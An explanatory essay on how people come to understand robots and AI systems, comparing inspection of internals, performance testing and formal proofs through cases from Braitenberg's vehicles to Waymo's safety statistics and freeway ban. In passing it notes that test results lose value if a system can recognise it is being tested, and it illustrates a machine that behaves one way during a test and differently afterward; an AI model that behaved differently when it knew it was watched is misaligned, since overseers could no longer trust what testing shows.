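# Transparency and Inspection as Ways to Understand AI and Robots

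## What does it mean to understand a robot?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides on a movement and carries it out. Transparency is the degree to which a robot, or any other AI system, makes its goals, state and decision process available to the people concerned. Researchers have long disagreed about how much transparency a robot needs. Some hold that understanding a machine requires examining how it works inside, while others accept a long record of tests or a mathematical proof. The dispute has sharpened as engineers have replaced hand-written controllers with neural networks trained on data, which can do a job well even though nobody, including their makers, can point to the part that does it.

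Suppose a robot arm is told to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate. The gripper comes down, closes and rises, but the bowl drops back onto the table. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same scene as its running example, except that the gripper closes short of the bowl. Anyone watching can see the failure, but they cannot tell whether the robot misjudged where the bowl was or decided too early to close, and these two faults need different repairs.

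People who deal with the arm want to know different things about it:

- Somebody working beside it wants to know what it will do next.
- The operator wants to know why the bowl fell.
- The engineer wants to know what to change so that it stops happening.
- The owner of the bowl wants to know who is responsible.

The four aims of understanding a robot are prediction, diagnosis, repair and responsibility. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) reach a similar list in *IEEE P7001*, a paper on a draft engineering standard for transparency, by asking who needs the information. The user of a care robot might ask what it would do if they fell. Bystanders should at least know that they are dealing with a machine. Safety certifiers need evidence of how the maker checked the robot. Accident investigators need to know what happened before the accident and, ideally, how the robot made its decisions. Lawyers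 need findings they can interpret in court. Developers are not among these groups because the standard requires them to supply the information. But Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, argue that developers benefit too, because seeing the decision process could let them debug a robot much as programmers debug ordinary software.

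It is possible to achieve one of these aims without another. An operator who has seen the arm drop every glossy bowl can predict the next drop without knowing the cause. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) treats prediction as a condition for using a robot at all, and gives the example of a machine that acts as intended 99% of the time but, at 10,000 movements a day, makes 100 mistakes a day. That rate is enough for a factory to budget for breakages, but not for the person next to the arm to work out which hundred movements to stay clear of.

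### From camera image to movement

*MANGO* (2026), a paper on automated testing of robot software, describes the control loop of one recent kind of robot. At each step, the software receives camera images, an instruction in words and the robot's state, such as its joint angles. It returns a short sequence of movements, and the control system works out how each joint must turn. The arm then moves, and the cameras record the changed scene.

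The part of the software that turns what the robot senses into what it does next is the policy. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of the field, write it in this form:

π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ] and Aₜ = [aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁]

Iₜ stands for the images at time t, ℓₜ for the instruction and qₜ for the state of the robot's body. Aₜ is a "chunk" of h future actions, and π gives the probability of each possible chunk for a given observation. Actions are grouped into chunks because a large model often computes only a few times a second, while a robot often needs tens to hundreds of commands a second. So the command that closed the gripper on the bowl may be based on an image taken several movements earlier.

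Two policies can both fit this formula and have nothing in common internally. Theodorou and colleagues work with robots that follow hand-written plans made of named drives, competences and single actions. The robot may call on these elements thousands of times a minute, so a developer needs a good display to pick out an element, trace which others led to it and see the sensor reading that triggered it. If such a plan had run the bowl arm, the engineer might have found a step called "close gripper" with a distance threshold two centimetres too large.

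A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers build one by adapting a network already trained on images and text from the web. Most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters, according to Kadam and Parsa. Most of these are weights, unlabeled numbers that training adjusts. For each input, each layer produces more numbers, called its activation. Ahmed and colleagues state that no single number in an activation, or coordinate, has a meaning that a person could name. They attribute this to superposition, in which the network represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates. Each coordinate therefore mixes parts of many quantities, and one quantity, such as the coming movement of the gripper, is spread over several coordinates.

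A robot may also have no plan to inspect. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes the policy from a planner, which proposes subgoals or compares alternatives, and from a world model, which predicts what will happen. A policy can act without either. Engineers train an end-to-end system as a whole, from sensor data to action, and it needs no intermediate step that people can read. Some engineers add such a step deliberately. Kadam and Parsa describe hierarchical VLAs in which one network produces a subtask in words, or a path for the gripper to follow, and a second network carries it out.

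### Being allowed to look, and making sense of what is there

A robot's internals are everything between its input and its actions: code, plans, stored estimates, weights and activations. A black box is a system that people know only by its inputs and outputs. A system can be a black box because its maker keeps the internals secret, or because people can see the internals but can't understand them. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), acknowledges that a system can be technically transparent but too complicated for the transparency to help anyone.

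Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, readers' lack of technical training, and opacity that comes from the nature and scale of machine learning itself. A court order can end secrecy, and a programming course can help with lack of training. Neither does much about the third kind, where Burrell sees a mismatch between optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning" (quoted in *Data over dialogue*, 2025).

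How deep this opacity goes is debatable. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that a competent person could understand in principle but not in practice, because they have too many weights and connections, from systems that nobody could understand even in principle. Better instruments might make the first kind understandable, but not the second. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that the learning process remains opaque even with full access to the learning mechanism, so restricted access cannot be the only cause of opacity.

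A system is inspectable if a person with access to its internals can draw correct conclusions from them. This depends on the person and the instruments as much as on the machine. It also depends on scale. MIRI points out that a logical system of 200 rules may be easier to read than a probabilistic network of 200 nodes, but it is much less clear which is easier at 100,000 of each. A hand-written controller can become so long that it is as opaque as a neural network.

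An explanation describes the robot's behaviour in terms its audience can follow, and a good one need not describe what happened inside the robot. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) distinguishes two kinds of explanation for statements by AI systems: a rationalising explanation, which gives reasons why a conclusion is sound, and a process explanation, which describes how the system actually reached it. The same distinction applies to the arm. "The bowl was close enough to grasp" would be a reasonable justification for closing the gripper, but it might have played no part in the computation that closed it, so anyone diagnosing or repairing the arm needs a process explanation.

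People can sometimes predict what a robot will do without any explanation of how it works. Roboticists call a movement legible when an observer can infer the robot's goal from it. For example, a legible arm reaches for a bowl in a way that soon lets a bystander tell it is not reaching for the cup. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes legibility from interpretability, which means showing how the AI works inside.

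### Three ways of finding out

Inspection means examining a robot's internals and, where possible, changing one of them while the robot runs to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. In the bowl example, Ahmed and colleagues used inspection to report an early decision to close the gripper. However, their written diagnoses named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 failed attempts by one VLA.

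Performance testing means judging the robot by how often it succeeds or fails in trials, in simulation or in service. The tester needs no access to the robot's internals and gets a success rate for the conditions tested.

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, a model of the system always satisfies a specification, which is an exact statement of some property. The computer scientist John Fox, whom MIRI quotes, warned in 1993 that such a proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions of use.

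The three overlap in practice. Proving something about a controller usually requires access to it, even if nobody finds it readable. MIRI's overview presents inspection as a way to supplement testing with further checks.

### How strong is the claim?

The argument for inspection has three versions. The strongest is that people can't understand a robot at all without inspecting it. A weaker version is that inspection is necessary to answer some questions, such as why a particular bowl fell, but that other methods can answer questions such as how often bowls fall. The weakest is only that inspection is useful, because it lets people learn sooner or more easily what they could have found out anyway.

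Different evidence counts against each claim. If somebody who has never seen the inside of a robot can reliably predict what it will do, inspection is not necessary for all understanding. A defender can reply that this sort of prediction isn't real understanding, but if "understanding" just means knowing the inner causes, the claim is true by definition and we learn nothing about robots from it. Judging the claim by the four aims avoids this problem. It is much harder to show that inspection is necessary for none of them, because a critic must show that tests or proofs serve diagnosis, repair and responsibility as well as they serve prediction. Even the claim that inspection is merely useful could fail, if inspection regularly misled people or took more effort than it was worth.

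Two early and much-cited demands for transparency are weaker than the strongest version of that demand. In September 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder of research, helped to bring together a group of technologists, lawyers, artists and social scientists who drew up five rules for people who design, sell and use robots. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprints the rules as they first appeared online in 2011. The fourth rule is that robots should not be designed to deceive and exploit vulnerable users, and that "instead their machine nature should be transparent". The version for general readers omits the word "transparent" and warns only against using the illusion of emotions and intent to exploit people.

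The EPSRC group worried that people would become attached to robots. Their example is a robot toy whose maker tells a fond owner that the toy has needs, then charges to meet them. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls striking agreement among the academics that the greatest moral hazard came from robots' charisma and people's eagerness to invest their own identity in machines. The group wanted people to be able to "lift the curtain", and considered bar-codes or a public register of what each robot does. They found this transparency rule the hardest to word. Theodorou and colleagues later objected that a manual on a website would satisfy it, leaving the user to find, read and understand the manual. They wanted a robot to supply, on request, accurate information about its capabilities, goals, progress, sensor inputs and reliability.

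Under the fifth rule, people should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot, and the group suggested a licence and register like those for cars. A licence can be read without inspecting the robot's workings. Winfield and colleagues hold that accountability is impossible without adequate transparency, but their definition of transparency also covers information from the designers, such as records of development decisions, which narrows the difference between the two positions. A register can give an injured person a name to start from, but somebody has to establish what went wrong before blame can be divided between a designer and a user who modified the robot.

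The second demand concerns decisions. In *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) imagine a bank that uses an algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. The bank has hidden the applicants' race from the algorithm, yet approvals of black applicants keep falling. When ten equally qualified people apply as a test, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible. If it is a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of readable questions, an auditor might discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born or used to live in poor areas. They therefore argue that algorithms should be "transparent to inspection" as well as powerful and scalable.

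In this story, testing reveals the discrimination, through statistics and a trial. Inspection then shows the reason for it, which suggests what to change. This fits the view that only some questions require inspection. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also list predictability and responsibility as separate demands, which would be odd if transparency automatically provided them. They apply the whole list to algorithms that take over work with a social side, such as judging loan applications. They write that designing a robot arm to avoid crushing people raises new programming problems but no new ethical ones.

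Bostrom and Yudkowsky also doubt that inspecting the inside of an AI would always let people predict what it will do. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could not predict its particular moves, but they could justify confidence that the moves would tend towards a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect much the same of a future AI that works across many fields. An inspector might verify that it was searching for ethical solutions and still be unable to predict which solution it would find.

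## What can be learned about a robot by watching it?

People who can't open a robot may still learn to predict its behaviour by watching it. Working out what causes that behaviour is harder, because more than one mechanism could usually produce it. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, and it arises even in machines with two sensors and two wires.

### Fear and aggression

In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary machines, each slightly more complicated than the last. One of the earliest has a light sensor on each side at the front and a motor on each side at the back. A wire connects each sensor to a different motor, which turns faster when the sensor receives more light.

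Suppose a lamp stands ahead of the vehicle and to its right. The right sensor is closer to the lamp, so it sends the stronger signal. *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a chapter of robotics teaching notes, explains that if the wires run straight back, the right motor speeds up and the vehicle veers left, away from the light. If the wires cross, the left motor speeds up instead, and the vehicle turns towards the light and gathers speed until it hits the lamp. Braitenberg expected onlookers to call the straight-wired vehicle a coward and the cross-wired one aggressive, although the two differ only in where their wires end.

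Braitenberg drew from such cases a "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". An introduction to a vehicle simulator, also titled *Braitenberg Vehicles*, explains that guessing a structure from its behaviour is much harder than creating a structure that produces the behaviour. An analyst has to choose among all the wirings that could have produced the behaviour, a problem the inventor avoids by picking the wiring at the start.

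*Lab 4* (2007), a student exercise on Braitenberg's vehicles, quotes a passage in which he makes two claims. The first is that nobody can determine the hidden mechanism without opening the box, since "there are always many different mechanisms with identical behavior". This would hold even for an unbiased observer. The second is that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity, which the students had to check on three onlookers. *Robot transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) reports that even designers have difficulty decoding their own robots simply by observing them.

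### Grey Walter's tortoises

The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built machines of this kind decades before Braitenberg's book. In December 1949 he showed the press two small robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. *The first biologically inspired robots* (Holland, 2003) explains how they worked, using a circuit diagram and notes that Walter never published.

Each tortoise had a photocell, a touch contact under its shell, two motors, two relays and two vacuum tubes. In the dark, the steering motor kept turning the front wheel and photocell together, so the tortoise looped across the floor. When moderate light reached the photocell, a relay stopped the steering and ran the driving motor at full speed, which sent the tortoise roughly towards the light. A very bright light restarted the steering, and the tortoise veered off. A knock on the shell turned the two tubes from an amplifier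 into an oscillator, which flipped the relays about once a second until the tortoise worked itself free. Light had no effect during that time.

Walter had also connected a small lamp to the steering motor to show when the motor was on. In front of a mirror, the lamp had an effect he had not planned. Its reflection reached the photocell, which stopped the steering and turned off the lamp. Without the reflection, the steering and the lamp came back on. The tortoise flickered and jigged at the glass so distinctively that, Walter wrote, a biologist who saw an animal do this would be justified in crediting it with self-recognition.

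The tortoises' feeding had an equally plain cause. As the battery ran down, the amplifier weakened, so the bright lamp in the charging hutch no longer repelled the tortoise and it drove inside. An onlooker might well have called this hunger, but no part of the circuit measured how much charge was left. (Holland found no record that the whole cycle of feeding and leaving ever worked.)

Holland also had time-exposure photographs, in which candles on the tortoises' backs traced their paths. In one, Elsie approaches a lamp and then circles it. Walter's institute wrote in a caption that the excessive brightness repelled her. Holland points out that she could also have circled because the photocell kept losing its alignment with the lamp and the ordinary scanning resumed. Nobody can tell from the trail which happened. Another photograph, probably the one captioned "Recognition of self", looks to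 Holland more like a robot heading for the reflection of its candle and bumping into the mirror.

These doubts count in favour of inspection, since Holland needed the circuit to know which explanations were possible. But even with the circuit, he could not explain one long run towards a candle, because there seems to have been no light where the circuit required one. The diagram shows which mechanisms a tortoise had, but he would have needed a record of the relays to learn which one was operating on a particular evening.

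Walter saw part of the problem when he imagined a creature with only two nerve cells, A and B. He counted seven possible conditions: neither cell is active, only A is, only B is, both are active independently, A drives B, B drives A, or each drives the other. An observer can recognise the first four from behaviour alone, but Walter wrote that the last three "could only be identified by operating on the system". This means cutting the connection from A and checking whether B changes, which is a causal intervention.

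### The 1,001st bump

The mathematician Edward Moore formalized underdetermination in his 1956 paper *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*. Moore considered machines with a finite number of internal states. Each state gives an output, and each input moves the machine to a next state. An experimenter can choose the inputs and read the outputs but cannot look inside. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, a different machine would have given the same outputs, although some further experiment would tell the two apart.

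A copy of the original machine can behave identically throughout an experiment and differently afterward. It only needs an added counter that runs for as long as the experiment lasts and triggers the new behavior when it reaches the end.

Suppose one robot turns left every time it bumps into something. Another turns left at its first 1,000 bumps and right after that. A tester who bumps each robot 1,000 times gets two identical records. A longer test would expose this robot, but not one that changes only after the longer test ends. But anyone who can read the program will find the line that compares the bump count with 1,000.

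Moore's theorem concerns machines that would eventually behave differently, while Braitenberg's claim also covers machines that never do. Suppose one robot's program orders a left turn at every bump, while another's picks a direction at random but its steering has jammed to the left. As long as the jam holds, an onlooker can predict both robots perfectly. But to make them turn right, a mechanic would have to rewrite the first robot's program and free the second's steering. The difference between mechanisms therefore matters immediately for diagnosis and repair, but matters for prediction only if it will eventually affect behaviour.

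### When experiments are enough

Moore's theorem puts no limit on the size of the rival machine. It no longer applies if the tester knows the maximum number of internal states. The robot that changes at its 1,001st bump needs at least 1,001 states, one for each number of previous bumps from 0 to 1,000. Suppose the tester knows that a robot has no more than 1,000 states and that bumps are its only input. After 1,000 left turns in a row, the robot has either passed through all its states or begun to repeat itself, so the tester has proved, without opening it, that it will always turn left.

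Moore showed a similar result for machines with several inputs. If the number of states is known, different states can be told apart by experiment, and the machine can get from any state to any other, then a long enough experiment identifies it among all machines of that kind. The last condition rules out machines that one input can change permanently, because a tester with a single copy could not go back and try a different input.

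The price is the length of the experiment. A machine with n states, m inputs and p outputs can have any of

nⁿᵐ × pⁿ

different tables of transitions and outputs. For ten states, two inputs and two outputs that is about 10²³ tables, and even after removing those that merely number the states differently, more than 10¹⁶ remain. A clever tester does not have to rule them out one at a time, but some machines defeat cleverness. A lock with an eight-digit code needs only nine states to follow the code, yet a tester who gets no feedback before the lock opens may have to try 100 million codes.

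In 1987, the computer scientist Dana Angluin found a much faster method, an algorithm called L*, for a learner who has the help of a teacher. The learner can ask what the machine does with a particular sequence of inputs, starting from its initial state. The learner can also propose a complete model of the machine and ask whether the model is right. If it is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample, an input sequence on which the model and the machine behave differently.

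The algorithm fills in a table between proposals. Each row represents a sequence of inputs that leads to some state, and each column represents a further sequence that might distinguish one state from another. The algorithm treats rows with the same entries as the same state until a new column separates them. Each counterexample adds at least one state to the model, so the algorithm needs at most n proposals to learn a machine with n states. The total work grows only polynomially with n and the length of the longest counterexample.

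For the lock, the teacher's counterexample would be the code itself, which someone testing an unknown robot doesn't have. Angluin showed that random tests can replace the teacher, but the learner then gets a model that is probably right about most inputs of the kind it sampled and may well miss the lock's code. Every performance test raises the same statistical question of how much confidence its samples can justify.

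Neither method is practical for a large neural network. A network that carries 1,000 sixteen-bit numbers from one step to the next can have up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ internal states, so even a method whose running time is polynomial in the number of states would take far too long. Some robot policies keep no memory between steps, but they take images as input. The number of possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for such networks, has more than 360,000 digits. Without some assurance that similar images lead to similar movements, a tester would have to try every image.

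The tester of the bumping robot also needed to know how many states it could have. Watching can't establish that, so somebody has to inspect the design or measure the memory. Ten bits are enough to count 1,000 bumps. With 32 bits, a robot bumped once a second could take about 136 years to change direction.

### Seeing everything and getting it wrong

Looking inside a robot may not be enough to overcome underdetermination. *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"* (2001), a set of Brown University course notes, points out that an engineer who has the program or the wiring diagram may still find it hard to explain how the mechanism produces the behaviour. For instance, a diagram of Braitenberg's two wires has no units, so it doesn't show whether the strongest signal from the light sensor is enough to turn the motors at all.

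Marom, Meir and colleagues (2009), in *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, constructed a case in which access led to a wrong answer. They connected a small Lego robot with two ultrasonic sensors to a network of living nerve cells in a dish. An obstacle near either sensor triggered a stimulus to the cells, and an algorithm chose the robot's direction from the order in which eight of the cells first fired. In a 1,500-second run, the robot avoided every obstacle.

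They then imagined a neurophysiologist who has the recordings but not the design. This person suspects that the information lies in the total number of firings from moment to moment, regardless of which cell fired. A statistical classifier built on that idea identified the correct sensor for about 90% of new stimuli. The neurophysiologist would probably take this as confirmation, but would be wrong, because although the totals contained information about the obstacle, the algorithm that steered the robot never used them.

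One of the paper's reviewers, Ehud Ahissar, suggested that an experiment could rule out the weaker theory. Marom and colleagues accept that this might work for their robot, which has a single known design, but they doubt that evolved brains have such a design. Ahissar's suggestion seems right for robots. If an experimenter changed the order of firing but kept the totals the same, the robot would steer differently, and the theory about totals would fail. The neurophysiologist had no reason to try this from the recordings alone.

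### A microprocessor under the knife

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes a larger test of the same kind on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. The Apple I used this processor, and an Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Enthusiasts had already dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections of all 3,510 switching transistors. A simulator built from this map reproduces the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience and compared the results with what any student of computer architecture knows about a processor.

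In the lesion experiment, researchers disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it permanently on and checked whether the game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) None of the 186 transistors that these results seem to link to particular games, including Donkey Kong, is specialised for a game. They belong to simple circuits such as adders, which the games happen to use differently while they start up.

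The other methods gave partly true results that were not much more helpful. Some transistors switched at rates closely related to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five examples that Jonas and Kording show has a direct role in setting that brightness. A statistical analysis of how regions influence each other correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers for immediate use, affect the accumulator, which holds results. For Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but finding them does not explain how the chip processes information.

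Jonas and Kording agree that people should be careful about generalising from a chip to a brain, but most of the differences they list ought to make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, no randomness and far fewer parts. A stronger objection is that their experiments were crude. Starting a video game involves many operations at once, so a lesion can't isolate any one of them. Jonas and Kording concede this, and expect that lesions would have been far more informative if they had also controlled exactly which code the processor was executing. They also expect that anyone who knew processors contain adders could have looked for one. They criticise the approaches neuroscientists currently take, but do not claim that the chip is beyond a neuroscientist's understanding.

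The study therefore refutes the idea that enough data about a system's internals will by itself explain the system. It does not weaken the case for inspection by people who have a good hypothesis and can intervene precisely. It also shows, unexpectedly, that people can predict what a system will do without understanding how it works. The simulator, which came from inspecting the chip, predicts every output, including the result of every lesion, but someone could run it for years without learning what a register is.

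### Fourteen neurons

Randall Beer, who studies the mathematics of behaviour in animals and artificial agents, had the advantages that Jonas and Kording lacked. In *The dynamics of active categorical perception in an evolved model agent* (2003), he analysed a simulated agent that moves left and right to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Artificial evolution had set the connections of its fourteen-neuron network, so nobody had designed its method, but Beer had every connection strength and the exact equations for the body and the falling objects.

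Each neuron in a network of this type follows an equation of the form

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

Here yᵢ is the state of neuron i and τᵢ sets how slowly it changes. The sum adds the signals from the other neurons, where wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j, θⱼ is a constant that shifts that neuron's response, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps each signal between 0 and 1. Iᵢ is the input from the sensors. A reader with some calculus can follow any one of these equations, but the whole system is harder to understand because all fourteen neurons change together and every movement of the agent changes what its sensors receive next.

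Someone watching the agent would see it centre itself under an object and sweep back and forth before staying or moving off. To explain why the outcome differs for circles and diamonds, Beer had to study the system at three levels: the network, body and object as a single system; the way agent and object influence each other; and the properties of individual neurons. As part of this work, he calculated the speed at which the agent would eventually settle if the object stayed at a given position, and repeated this for each position. He could then show how the agent's actual movement lags behind this target speed, which keeps changing as the object falls.

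Complete access led to understanding here, since the analysis produced explanations and predictions that further experiments could test. But it took a long mathematical paper to analyze an agent with fourteen neurons and one task. Nobody could analyze a vision-language-action model the same way by hand, because it has billions of weights.

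## How much does performance testing show?

Counting catches would have been enough to find out how often Beer's agent caught a circle, without any of the mathematics. Performance testing has several advantages over inspection. The same method works for a hand-written plan, a network with billions of weights or a dish of living nerve cells. It measures whether a robot does its job, which is usually what its owner cares about most. It also requires no theory of the mechanism, so testers avoid the mistake of relying on a false one, which Marom and colleagues described.

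### Three thousand bowls

A tester can use a run of successes to put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the bowl arm fails with probability p at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't affect the others, the chance of n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The tester wants to show that p is below some limit r. If the arm failed at exactly the rate r, a perfect run would have probability (1 − r)ⁿ, and a worse arm would have a smaller chance still. To claim confidence C, the tester needs enough attempts to make this probability no larger than 1 − C:

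(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

For small r, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r, so taking logarithms of both sides gives

n ≈ ln(1/(1 − C)) / r

To show with 95% confidence that a robot arm fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. This number is ln 20, or about 3, divided by the failure rate of 1/1,000. If the arm drops one bowl during the test, the tester needs about 4,700 attempts in total.

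The 95% means that a tester who follows this rule has at most a 5% chance of passing an arm that fails, on average, at least once per 1,000 attempts. The chance that a particular arm is good once it has passed also depends on how common bad arms are, so it may not be 95%.

The rule means that rarer failures take more testing to rule out. For a machine that makes 10,000 movements a day, like the one Rachman and colleagues imagine, three days without a mistake are enough to show that it makes less than one mistake a day, but showing that it makes less than one a year takes three years without a mistake.

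Tests of real arms are often much shorter, because someone has to put the bowl back after each trial. If an arm succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, its observed success rate is 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. An arm at the bottom of that range would still succeed 18 or more times in about one of every 40 such tests, and an arm at the top would succeed 18 or fewer times equally rarely. Over 10,000 attempts, the weaker arm would drop about 3,200 bowls and the stronger one about 120. Another arm that succeeds in 15 of 20 trials has an interval of 51% to 91%, so these two tests don't establish which arm is better.

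Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. If a simulator repeats the same scene and the policy always responds in the same way, 3,000 attempts provide no more evidence than one. Testing a policy 3,000 times with a matt bowl doesn't establish a limit on its failure rate with a glossy one. The trials also stop resembling use if a system can recognise that it is being tested.

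### 271 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars. About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would need 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before the public started to use them.

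Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has nearly covered the first of these distances, mostly by carrying passengers. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That month Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, so its fleet covers in six weeks what Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would cover in a year.

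Waymo publishes how many crashes it has avoided compared with human drivers, both as a number and as a percentage. Together these give the approximate number of crashes on each side:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

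The counts include every crash of each type in which a moving or waiting Waymo made contact with another road user or object, whoever was at fault.

The human benchmark comes from police reports and estimates of how far people drive in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo's analysts give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary a lot by place. For example, the human rate of serious crashes is nearly four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The analysts also raise the human injury crash rate, because federal researchers estimate that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious crashes or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

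This benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones, so it shows what happens when a Waymo replaces the average driver. It doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person, and nobody has reliable figures for how many miles such people drive.

The precision of the comparison depends mainly on the number of Waymo crashes. For a count of three serious crashes, an exact 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If the human rate is right, that puts the true reduction in serious crashes between 85% and 99%. For injury crashes, of which there were 183, the range is narrower, from 79% to 85%. Both reductions are far too large to be due to chance.

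Results for a single city can be much weaker. By the end of March, Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 1.2 over the same distance. But a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time (e⁻¹·² ≈ 0.30). Waymo claims statistical significance in Atlanta only for airbag and injury crashes, which were more common.

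Death rates are even harder to assess. Waymo publishes no separate figure for fatal crashes because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Its count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so the published record contains at most about three fatal crashes, apart from any whose police report Waymo could not obtain. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would have died over the same distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo's record would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that. Showing this would take 275 million miles with no deaths, or about 435 million with one.

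Quartz, summarising a report in the *Los Angeles Times*, lists the main outside criticisms: the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, severe crashes are too few to support firm conclusions, and most of the data comes from Waymo or its research partners. There is a partial answer to the last objection, since Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal road safety regulator, it lets anyone download the data behind its comparison, and its methods have passed peer review. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quotes, thinks the consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions. The first two objections stand, although the shortage of severe crashes matters much more for conclusions about deaths than about injuries.

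Testing works well here for prediction. An insurer could use these figures to estimate next year's injury claims on the same streets without knowing how Waymo built its software. The figures also show where to look for improvements. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, 96% fewer than the 404 that human drivers would have had. For front-to-rear crashes, they had 88 instead of 169, a reduction of only 48%. The totals don't show why this reduction was smaller, or how often the other car ran into the Waymo.

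### Closed lanes on Route 101

In May 2026, Waymo stopped its freeway rides after its cars drove into construction zones. In its June recall report, the company described more than a dozen such incursions (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). At the end of July, Waymo was about to return to freeways around San Francisco after updating its software to handle closures better (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

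On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. The department complained of "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrections, Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries, and also paused its freeway rides in other states.

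The ban is compatible with Waymo's excellent safety record. The DMV was judging a different property from the one Waymo had measured. The comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, uses data that ended in June, and counts only crashes. Even on a city street, a car that drove through a construction site without hitting anything would add miles but no crashes, which would make Waymo's record look slightly better.

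People found the fault by watching the cars in traffic, which is a form of testing. Waymo's engineers could examine their own software all along, and their update still didn't end the incursions. So the episode doesn't show that inspection would have worked where testing failed. It does show how little an average over a huge number of miles can establish about an unusual situation. Potter reports that before the DMV lifts the ban, it wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. If "reliably" meant fewer than one error in 1,000 closures, the zero-failure rule would require about 3,000 closures without an error, and millions of miles on open roads would not count towards that total.

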